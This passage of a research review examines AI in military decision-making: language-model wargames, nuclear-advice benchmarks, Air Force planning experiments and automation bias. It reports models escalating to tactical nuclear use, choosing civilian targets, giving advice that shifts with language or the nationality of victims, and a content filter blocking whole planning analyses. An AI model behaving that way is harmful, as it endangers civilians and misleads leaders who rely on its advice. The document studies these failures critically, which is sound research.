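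History can't supply the missing probability. Even if 20 similar strikes had all ended without a wider war, the true risk per strike could still be 14 percent, because 20 strikes in a row would then end that way about one time in twenty. For nuclear weapons the record is even thinner. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, notes that no great-power crisis has led to nuclear use, so historians can only study crises that ended without it.

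Statistical tools can give a leader a lot of information about supplies, weather and likely losses. They can also warn of an offensive, which is more likely when fuel deliveries, vehicle movements and troop concentrations increase. But as Ogîgău-Neamțiu observes, an enemy who knows that software tracks vehicles can move some as a decoy while preparing an offensive elsewhere.

### The case for and against AI in the war room

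A small group of politicians and senior commanders usually decides whether to go to war, meeting under pressure and often after little sleep. When time is short, the commander may pick one plan by intuition, and the military staff develops only that one. Software could compare many more plans against the terrain, the available forces and the supplies, and show the group options it would not otherwise see.

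A model could also help against groupthink, in which members of a group keep their doubts to themselves because they want to agree. Advisers who owe their jobs to a president may hesitate to call the president's plan a mistake. An aide can ask a model to make the strongest case against the plan, or to describe how the enemy would see it, at any hour and without risking anyone's career.

An AI's objections help only if somebody asks for them and the leader takes them seriously. A model may also produce its own kind of groupthink. Pozniak and Sania warn that ministries and allies that rely on the same few models may all fail in the same way at once, so three memos that agree may not be independent. A foreign government that learns how the model responds could also exploit its weaknesses.

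Ranking the options also requires deciding how much weight to give each of the leader's competing aims. Pozniak and Sania would split the work into narrow tasks that people can test, such as listing what a treaty forbids, and have people combine the results.

### Models as leaders in simulated crises

Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which language models play leaders rather than advise them. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) is an early example, in which five models, now long out of date, played nations in wargames. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons.

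Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested whether models obey the principle of distinction, the law-of-war rule against attacking civilian objects. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted as states in 90 simulated crises across three regions. All three chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average casualty score of the models' actions rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These were ordinary commercial models, so the rates don't carry over to a system that a defence ministry has adapted and tested. But the nearly fourfold gap between models suggests that the choice of supplier could affect how often a system recommends strikes on civilian targets.

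The best-known recent simulation is by Kenneth Payne, of King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announced intention. They could choose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

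At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of those cases the model had chosen a less extreme move, and the game escalated it under an accident rule that sometimes replaces a move with a more extreme one.

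GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight against other models. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects. Still, a ministry that tested such a model only on questions without time pressure could wrongly conclude that it was always restrained.

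The rules of the game explain some of the escalation. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. None of the listed ways to win or lose depended on how many civilians died. In some scenarios, a leader was also told that the opportunity might not come again.

A smaller test suggests that the goal given to an AI matters a great deal. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, in which the AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely. The states staged some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used. They ran each version only a few times,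 and their game differed from Payne's in more than one way, so they don't claim to know which difference mattered.

### Models as advisers

In other tests, a model recommends an action to a state, which is closer to what an adviser does. The largest, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. They came from CSIS and Scale AI, which sells planning software to the US military.

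Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers on escalation, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent. The answers also varied when a question was repeated. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two aides who asked the same question could therefore bring a president opposite advice. Asking the question many times and showing the president the range of answers would at least reveal this inconsistency.

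The advice also depended on which state was asking. On average across the models, 31 percent of answers for North Korea included a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 10 percent for the United States. The difference may reflect the states' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias, and some answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

An informal test of newer models is harder to explain that way. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to save 1,000 of their own civilians with a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. Opus 5.5, from the same company, did not show this pattern. The study was one person's test of a single scenario, but a government could easily repeat it before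 buying a model.

An AI model's advice can depend even on the language of the question. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed state whose opponent could not retaliate. The instructions presented the scenario as a board game, said that the leadership expected to win, and did not mention civilians. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in nearly every condition, whatever the language. A launch always won this game at no risk, so the launch rates are weak evidence of what the models would recommend in a real crisis. The effect of language is more worrying, because an official choosing which language to use is unlikely to expect that choice to affect advice on nuclear weapons.

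The results look very different depending on the design of the test.

| Study | What the model did | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Led a state over many turns, with rules that rewarded escalation | In 95% of games |
| League and Dawson | Led a state and set its own aims | None, apart from demonstrations |
| League and Dawson | Same game, but one side had orders to settle the dispute on its terms | Yes (no rate given) |
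| Touchent | Advised a state that could win by launching, with no retaliation | In 0 to 100% of runs, depending on model, scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advised a state, choosing one of five options | In under 2% of answers |

Part of the gap between the top and bottom rows arises because Payne counts games, which averaged about 31 choices each, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. If each choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of 31-choice games would include it at least once.

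### From a simulated leader to an advised one

In these tests, the model's decisions take effect without human review. A real president can reject an AI's advice, ask the generals or wait a day, and cares about things the game doesn't score. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The 95 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often a president with an AI adviser would use nuclear weapons.

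The simulations are more useful for finding weaknesses that would also affect advice. If a deadline, a stated goal or a change of language can reverse what a model does in a game, it may also reverse what the model recommends, and an aide in a hurry may not notice which words caused the change. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, a 2026 study, also found that framing a dispute over Greenland around coercion raised the rate of escalation across eight models from 10.7 to 28.6 percent.

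A leader can also reject a model's recommendation and still be influenced by its list of options. Suppose an aide asks for three responses to a blockade and the model offers talks, a naval escort and a nuclear threat. The president chooses the escort, but the nuclear threat now looks like a normal option. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that offer nuclear threats this readily could help normalize such threats.

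None of these tests shows how much a model would change a person's decision, or whether people would do better alone. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, though they cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Researchers could give former ministers and officials the same crisis, let half of them consult a model, and compare the final decisions. They would need many participants, because experts disagree with one another.

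### What leaders use, and what they have promised

Pozniak and Sania explain that governments have reasons to hide which tools they use in diplomacy and security, and that suppliers have commercial reasons to say little about failures. Outside research is also scarce, and when they screened 79,954 papers, they found only 12 on evaluating AI for foreign policy.

No government seems to have acknowledged taking a model's advice on whether to go to war. The closest documented programmes serve military headquarters. According to Drinkall, the Pentagon awarded the Thunderforge contract in March 2025 to a team that included Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril. Thunderforge uses language models to draft plans and run wargames for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. A plan from such a headquarters can reach a president. So can a summary that an analyst wrote with a chat assistant, and the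 president may not know that software wrote part of it.

Governments have said more about nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan) have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use them. The two exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

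A promise that a human will make the final decision doesn't necessarily cover the steps before it. Suppose a warning centre's software labels a radar signal as an incoming attack with 95 percent confidence, and another program drafts three responses. The president has a few minutes and picks one. The government has kept its promise, but software classified the signal as an attack and narrowed the president's options. To cover these earlier steps, governments would have to say which of them may use AI and how a person can check the results in the time available.

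## Do staffs with AI plan better, or only faster, and what work is left to people?

AI tools can draft a military plan in seconds, and several American experiments have timed them. The evidence that the plans are better is much weaker, mainly because speed is easier to measure than quality.

A fair test would give the same planning problem to similar staffs, some with the tool and some without. If each staff has to work both ways, half should start with the tool and half without, because people usually do better at their second attempt. Experienced officers would then rate the plans without knowing which ones the tool had helped write. They would judge whether each plan could work, what losses and resources it would involve, and whether it served the commander's purpose. Planning time would include the time people spent checking and correcting the drafts. Having the tool write some plans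 alone would also help show whether people improve its work or make it worse.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has come closest to such a test. In 2025 it ran three experiments in Las Vegas on battle management, the job of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. The experiments were called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and Air Force programmers had about two weeks to build their tools for each one.

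| Experiment | Task | People without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, summer 2025 | Decisions during a combat scenario | Starting point for the comparison | Seven times as fast, with three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choosing a weapon system for each target | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, not all workable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Complete courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% workable | Under a minute, 97% workable for the best tool |

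Only the published results of DASH 1 compare a staff using AI with the same staff working without it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes American and Canadian personnel working through one scenario by hand and then a similar one with the AI tools. Practice may explain some of the sevenfold speedup, but probably not all of it. The Air Force said the machine's errors were "on par with human error", so it was claiming that staffs made more decisions of about the same quality.

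In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) again reports that the tools were about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious, telling reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a plan to use infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather.

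Breaking Defense calculated that the software wrote plans about 400 times as fast as people did, not counting the time needed to check them. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan for subtle errors, the staff with AI has ten checked plans after about 20 minutes, and the staff without it has three after 22 minutes. The speed advantage per plan falls from about 400-fold to less than fourfold. The staff with AI still has more plans to choose from, provided the officer checking them knows enough to find the errors.

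DASH 3 has produced the most quoted evidence that AI plans better. American, Canadian and British operators worked on problems such as rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged or protecting a disabled navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that judges considered 97 percent of the plans made with AI "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of those made without it. This roughly means that a plan could work with the fuel, time and forces available, so a plan can meet the standard and still be a poor choice.

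The conditions favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately took participants outside their normal training. One had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone had about 20 pages to read beforehand, including tables of missile and jammer performance, which people forgot or misremembered under time pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data and spreadsheets and translated the written material into a form its software could use. The simulation could not fully include the effects of weather, so organisers added them by hand as events in the scenario.

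A real war would also confront tired people with unfamiliar problems, so the 48 percent has some relevance. But it probably understates what the same officers could do on a familiar task, and information about an enemy won't arrive in tidy spreadsheets. The 97 percent is the best tool's result, and Henley gives no rates for the others. Neither Henley nor Ohlund gives the number of plans behind the percentages or says whether the judges knew who had written each plan.

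The DASH 3 figures compare software with people, but the Air Force wants people to use the software. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The Air Force has not published how good the plans were after operators finished them, or how long the finishing took. According to Ohlund, none of the tools was ready for operational use, and writing courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out.

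A later DASH had a better design. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a crew that did baseline runs and then runs with the companies' tools, while software measured each trial. The rules of engagement changed during the scenarios. The release contains no results, so we can't tell whether the crew planned better with the tools.

### What language models leave out

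Planning begins with mission analysis, in which a staff works out what the problem is. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this. Military planners invented ten crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and listed 1,257 things a good analysis should contain or avoid. In one crisis, the United States sends forces to protect civilians in Cuba while the president also wants plans for regime change, to be used only if he later approves them. A good analysis should point out that the two aims conflict, because any sign of an invasion plan would undermine the case for protecting civilians.

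The researchers gave the documents to twenty recent models, and the best met 62 percent of the requirements. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, the pass rate was 58 percent when the answer appeared in one document, 49 percent when the model had to combine several, and 33 percent when it had to make a judgement that none of the documents contained. The models were best at listing what the force must or must not do (72 percent) and worst at working out what the commander would need to know to make later decisions (31 percent).

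About 60 percent of the failures were omissions, which are hard for a reviewer to catch because every sentence in the draft may be correct. Each analysis also contained three to five of the mistakes that the planners had listed, such as treating an uncertain report as a fact. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off every analysis of one crisis and four out of five of another, so a staff that relied on it would have had to write those by hand.

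MA-Bench measures quality far more closely than the DASH experiments did, but it includes no analyses by human staffs, so the 62 percent could be better or worse than a tired division staff would manage. Four experienced planners who graded a sample of the answers agreed with one another only moderately, which suggests that a human staff's work might not score near 100 percent either. Scale AI, which ran the test, sells its own planning software, but the results aren't flattering enough to look like advertising.

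### What happened in staff wargames

For *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) watched officers use Scale AI's Donovan, an AI assistant, in two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Donovan ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

In a game about the Pacific on 18 July, the organisers discouraged one team from using Donovan at the start. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but required resources the team didn't have. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, and one of them still defended the plan: "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

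Wilcox and Metcalf call this anchoring, meaning that an early suggestion shapes everything people consider afterwards. A colonel's bad first idea can also anchor a team, and Wilcox and Metcalf report no comparison with a team that worked without AI. The game therefore illustrates the danger but does not measure how common it is.

On 1 July, trainee Army strategists had to propose a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's initial recommendation. But neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, and the lead facilitator remarked that students had been leaving it out since it became less prominent in the news. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that a language model cannot reason about a situation without precedent, though they describe their evidence as "anecdotal and experiential". One session with one old model can't establish that conclusion,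 especially since the students missed Taiwan too. It does show that a team cannot count on an assistant to notice what everyone else has forgotten.

Speed might improve the quality of plans indirectly. Staffs that run short of time often skip the wargame, and software could make it quick enough to include. In an exercise described in Small Wars Journal, two groups with AI completed nine turns of a wargame in under three hours, while teams working by hand completed one or two turns each. Nine seems to be the combined total for the two AI groups, which would mean four or five turns per group.

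The groups with AI also ran hundreds of random simulations within each turn, and the article counts their nine turns as equal to 900 turns done by hand. But every run uses the same assumptions about the enemy, so they can all be wrong in the same way.

### COA-GPT and the body count

In an earlier test, Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich evaluated AI-generated plans by running them in StarCraft II, a strategy computer game. They built the planning system, *COA-GPT* (2024), for research at the US Army Research Laboratory. Its language model reads a description of the mission, with military doctrine in its instructions, and gives each unit an order. A person could comment on a plan and have the system revise it.

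The main score added 10 points for destroying an enemy unit or taking key ground and subtracted 10 for losing a friendly unit or having it retreat. Even without human comments, COA-GPT scored higher on average than the other AI programs, but it also lost more friendly units. It gave each unit one order at the beginning, while some of the other programs could issue new orders throughout the fight. The game involved little chance, and the comparison did not include a human staff.

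The scoring can make very different plans look equally good. A plan that destroys eight enemy units and loses five earns 30 points, and so does a plan that destroys two, takes a bridge and loses nobody. Most commanders would strongly prefer one to the other.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Major Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian Army compares COA-GPT's scores to the body counts the United States used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units exaggerated the number of enemy dead to please their superiors, and even an accurate count would have been a poor guide to the enemy's determination to continue. A later study by General Douglas Kinnard found that only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure. COA-GPT's scores likewise leave out civilian harm, the enemy's will to fight and the long-term consequences of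 a battle.

One reply is that staffs already plan with crude numbers when they compare the strength of the two sides, estimate rates of advance and predict casualties. Gallitelli cites Christopher Lawrence's work on 752 battles between 1904 and 1991, which found such numbers useful. Gallitelli accepts that planners need them to decide how many troops a task requires, but objects to treating them as a prediction of who will win. A staff can also read a written score and argue with it, which is harder to do with a general's private preference.

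The reply is less convincing when software searches for the plan with the best score. Suppose the score overrates plans that endanger civilians. A staff that writes three plans may not produce such a plan, but software that writes 300 probably will, and will rank it near the top. A flaw in the score therefore matters more as the software compares more plans. A staff could reduce this danger by using the score only to discard clearly bad plans, then comparing the rest by judgement.

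Gallitelli proposes that a future version of COA-GPT give risk estimates instead of a single score and adjust its orders as the fight develops. These changes would help with uncertainty, but they wouldn't account for anything the designers had left out of the score. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* reports that researchers have since brought COA-GPT to a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin in California. The stated aim is to cut planning from hours or days to seconds.

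### From assembling the picture to interpreting it

If software writes the first draft, the staff's work changes even when the plan does not improve. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, draws on four years of observing the XVIII Airborne Corps's experiments with AI targeting. Traditionally, separate staff sections study their own reports and combine them in meetings. AI software does much of the sorting and matching, and people spend more of their time judging what the result means and how much risk to accept.

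In Pfaff's example, software flags an unusual pattern of enemy armoured vehicles, which are too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. The soldiers suggest explanations, such as a feint or an attempt to protect nearby air defences, and set the software to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support one or the other. The software can find the pattern by itself, but the soldiers have to decide which explanations are worth testing.

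Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer that more data helps to find, such as the type of vehicle in a picture. The enemy commander's intent is a mystery, which may stay uncertain however much data the staff collects. Pfaff would give much of the work on puzzles to machines and leave the judgement of mysteries to people.

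The MA-Bench results partly support this division of work, since the models were much better at finding facts than at making judgements. But they missed 42 percent of the requirements whose answers appeared in a single document. For now, a staff that leaves fact-finding to the models may be working from incomplete information.

Pfaff also explains why the quality of plans is hard to test. An analyst can check whether software correctly labelled a vehicle a tank by looking at the photograph again. But nobody can check in advance whether a plan will work, and the outcome doesn't show how good the plan was, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have been lucky. Pfaff would therefore judge the whole arrangement of people and machines by how clearly it represents the situation, how well it helps people form and test explanations, and whether it improves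 with feedback. These criteria would help a headquarters design its procedures, but would not help a commander choose between two plans.

Staffs may not use the time they save for interpretation. A commander who can get ten plans in the time one used to take may ask for ten. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, argues that AI makes adequate documents easy to produce and can hide the points where somebody has to choose. On this view, headquarters most lack the willingness to say no. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, found little sign of a revolution in office work at the Pentagon.

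### Proposals to replace the Napoleonic staff

Most Western headquarters still divide their staff into sections, such as intelligence and logistics, an arrangement that critics trace to Napoleon's time. If software can gather each section's information, armed forces may need fewer people and different sections.

Gallitelli summarises a proposal by Benjamin Jensen of CSIS to have AI agents combine intelligence reports, model threats and do other routine staff work. A smaller group of officers would then keep revising the plan with the agents. Jensen argues that today's large headquarters coordinate badly and make easy targets, as Ukrainian strikes on Russian command posts have shown. Jensen also warns that general-purpose models may lack military knowledge and that users may stop thinking for themselves.

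Richards and Arrington (2026) make a more limited proposal in *The Machine Staff*. They would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely keep the part that coordinates it and takes responsibility for it. They would start with the running estimate, the assessment of the situation that each staff section keeps up to date for the commander.

| Proposal | What it would cut | What it would add or keep |
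|---|---|---|
| Jensen | Routine work in the separate sections, and the size of command posts | AI agents, and a small group that revises plans continuously |
| Richards and Arrington | Work on intelligence summaries and running estimates | Experienced officers who coordinate the work and take responsibility for it |
| Gallitelli | Some routine staff work | Data analysts, specialists in working with AI, and teams that try to make the software fail |
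| Wilcox and Metcalf | Nothing on a large scale yet | Officers who think through a problem before asking the software |

A smaller headquarters is easier to hide and move, but it has fewer people to spare. Suppose an intelligence section has twelve officers in two shifts of six, and the army cuts it to four, two per shift, because software now writes the estimate. Then the network fails and one of the two officers on duty is wounded. The other has to do by hand what six people did before, and may never have practised it. Richards and Arrington recognise this danger and want the Pentagon to try different structures in a single headquarters first. The trial would be most useful if it included days without a network and compared the results with those of a headquarters that kept its full staff.

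Wilcox and Metcalf doubt that the software yet justifies any large reorganisation. The language models in their work could not reliably calculate, reason about real terrain or retain information over a long exercise. Developers are closing some of these gaps by connecting models to maps and calculators. Staffs will still need somebody who understands the plan well enough to explain it and take responsibility for it.

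### Do people lose the skill?

Cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool, is often sensible. Pfaff points out that pilots use checklists because even a skilled pilot can't reliably keep every step in mind. Pilots who use checklists still practise flying, but a planning assistant may do the work through which officers learn to plan.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that a commander's intuition develops through practice and depends on continued experience. They use the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term *coup d'œil* for the ability to grasp a whole situation quickly. If software always proposes an answer first, officers get less practice at forming their own.

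Emelia Probasco makes a wider case in the Foreign Affairs essay *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), arguing that growing use of AI could weaken the judgement on which the military depends. The evidence includes studies in which professionals did worse once they lost AI assistance. Probasco does not object to military AI in general, and has also argued that systems such as Maven save a great deal of staff work.

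Performance may drop when the tool is removed because people have lost a skill, or because they have reorganised their work around the tool and need a few days to readjust. A test could separate the two by measuring performance immediately after the tool is removed and again some weeks later. It would also need a group that never had the tool, in case everyone's performance changed for some other reason. Results from other professions may not transfer exactly, because a staff officer makes a full plan for a large operation far less often than most professionals do their routine work. The loss could be worse for officers because they have fewer chances to practise.

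Researchers have also studied people while they still have the tool. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes work at the Wharton business school in which users checked a language model's answers less and less, and sometimes followed them even when they knew the answers were wrong. This is evidence of reliance, which may lead to a loss of skill but is not the same thing. An officer who accepts a bad plan from the tool may still be able to write a good one without it.

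### How a junior officer learns to check a plan

For now, many of the people who review AI plans learned to write plans by hand. A major who has prepared dozens of supply estimates knows that convoys usually arrive late and that somebody has to unload the trucks at night. A lieutenant who has only reviewed estimates written by software may find an error in the arithmetic but never ask who will unload the trucks. This weakness in review would appear slowly, as officers who learned with the software replace those who learned without it.

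The skills worth keeping are the ones a reviewer needs to notice that something in a plan is wrong or missing. Few staffs would gain much by retyping coordinates or drawing every map by hand, and an officer can check a convoy's travel time without being quick at long division. Officers can also learn by reviewing plans. A lieutenant with an assistant can study far more plans than earlier lieutenants could, and can ask why each one places its reserve where it does. But the lieutenant learns little without finding out which plans were good and why, and the assistant's explanation may be wrong.

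Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that officers think about a problem before putting it to the software, and see models fail in training before using them in real planning. They also recommend that users who no longer understand the plan stop and work without the machine until they do. A staff college could routinely have students write their own mission analysis, then get the machine's version and explain every difference. An officer who has already written down what matters is more likely to notice if the software leaves it out.

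An instructor could also plant errors in a plan and count how many the students find. The plan might use infrared-guided weapons on a foggy day, or leave out a neighbouring unit whose road the convoy needs. MA-Bench publishes its scenarios, requirements and every graded analysis, so students could grade the same analyses and compare their grades with the benchmark's. If students who had always planned with AI found fewer errors than students who had learned by hand, a college would have evidence of a loss of skill before those students reached a headquarters.

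This training takes time, and saving time is the main reason for buying the software. A planning cell that already skips steps will be tempted to skip practicing without AI too. Commanders would have to schedule that practice and protect the time for it, as they do with weapons training, and test the staff by switching the software off without warning during an exercise.

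## When do people rely on a machine too much, and when too little?

Officers who check every line that software produces save little time, but if they check nothing, they pass on all its mistakes. Ideally, they would have calibrated trust and check most carefully where the software is least reliable. In practice, people accept too much because of automation bias, and too little because of algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right or more reliable than their own judgement.

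### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A person who follows wrong advice makes an error of commission, as when a detection program labels a gravel lorry as a rocket launcher and an analyst nominates the lorry as a target. A person who misses something because the machine didn't flag it makes an error of omission, as when the program draws no box around a real launcher and the analyst scrolls past it. Omissions are harder to find afterwards because nothing on the screen records them.

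The best-known experiment on both errors used a simulated cockpit. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports it, and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight sessions of about eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving circle. They also watched a map and gauges, and pressed a button when the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone.

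Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but said the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
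| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The figures in the two middle rows are calculated from Skitka's error counts and totals. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and 23 percent followed all six.

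The students with the aid had a higher total score than those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about 6 on the twelve events where the aid failed. The published abstract says that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true only of those twelve events. Still, the students would have done better without the aid if a mistake on one of the twelve mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as an ordinary mistake, and in war a single missed missile can matter far more than that.

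The students estimated that the aid was right about 81 percent of the time, but it was right 94 percent of the time. People can therefore rely too much on a system they say they don't fully trust, so surveys about trust are a poor guide to behaviour.

Skitka suggests that people who make errors of commission may not look at the other information, or may look at it and give it too little weight. A clearer display might help people who don't look, but would do less for someone who has seen the right gauge and believes the machine anyway.

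In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Professional pilots made such errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make pilots feel accountable for how they used the automation, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also falsely remembered seeing cues they had expected.

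### Why a more accurate system can produce more over-reliance

David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found in a 2016 review that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied (cited in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). So improving a system can make its users less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

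A likely reason for this accuracy paradox is that checking takes effort, and people keep doing it only if they sometimes find a mistake. If each check takes 30 seconds and a program is right 80 percent of the time, an operator finds a mistake about every two and a half minutes. If the program is right 98 percent of the time, finding one takes about 25 minutes. After a few hours of confirming correct answers, many people will look less closely.

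Suppose the operator checks 90 percent of the weaker program's recommendations but only 10 percent of the better one's, and a check always finds any mistake. In 1,000 recommendations, the weaker program makes 200 mistakes, and 20 get through. The better program makes only 20 mistakes, but the operator misses 90 percent of them instead of 10 percent, so 18 still get through.

Checking less is partly sensible here, because the operator gets almost the same result with 100 checks as with 900. It becomes over-reliance when missing a mistake is worse than spending the time to find it. Twenty-five minutes of checking is justified to prevent a strike on the wrong building, but not to find a spelling mistake in a memo.

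Seeing a system make a mistake can push people towards algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research showing that people distrust a system more after it fails, even if it is normally very reliable. An operator's trust may therefore depend on how recently the system failed, which is a poor guide to whether its current answer is right.

### An experiment with 9,000 people

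Earlier experiments mostly used small American samples, and few had a military task. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Russia, the United States and several of its allies. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

Everyone did five practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. Something partly covered the aircraft, and in the five harder rounds it completely hid one of the three features. After answering, people usually received advice and could change their answers.

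In eight of the nine conditions, the adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and gave either the right or the wrong answer. In the ninth, people received no advice and could not change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to be overconfident, and people who knew a lot to find a balance. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. In their statistical model, people at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with some background and fell to 16 percent for people at the top.

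People also changed their answers more often if they had done badly in practice. When AI advised them, those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. An extensively tested human analyst persuaded people most often, but when the adviser was still in testing, people followed the AI more than the human.

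The curve matches the theory, but changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well, so the group at the 25 percent peak listened most to AI, but only some of that was automation bias. The fall to 16 percent also depends on few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a 0-to-1 index and only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly.

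The advice was also right only about half the time, even when the adviser was described as extensively tested. People got no results after the practice rounds, so they couldn't discover this. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so it was reasonable for them to follow an adviser with a good description.

### West Point cadets and young civilians

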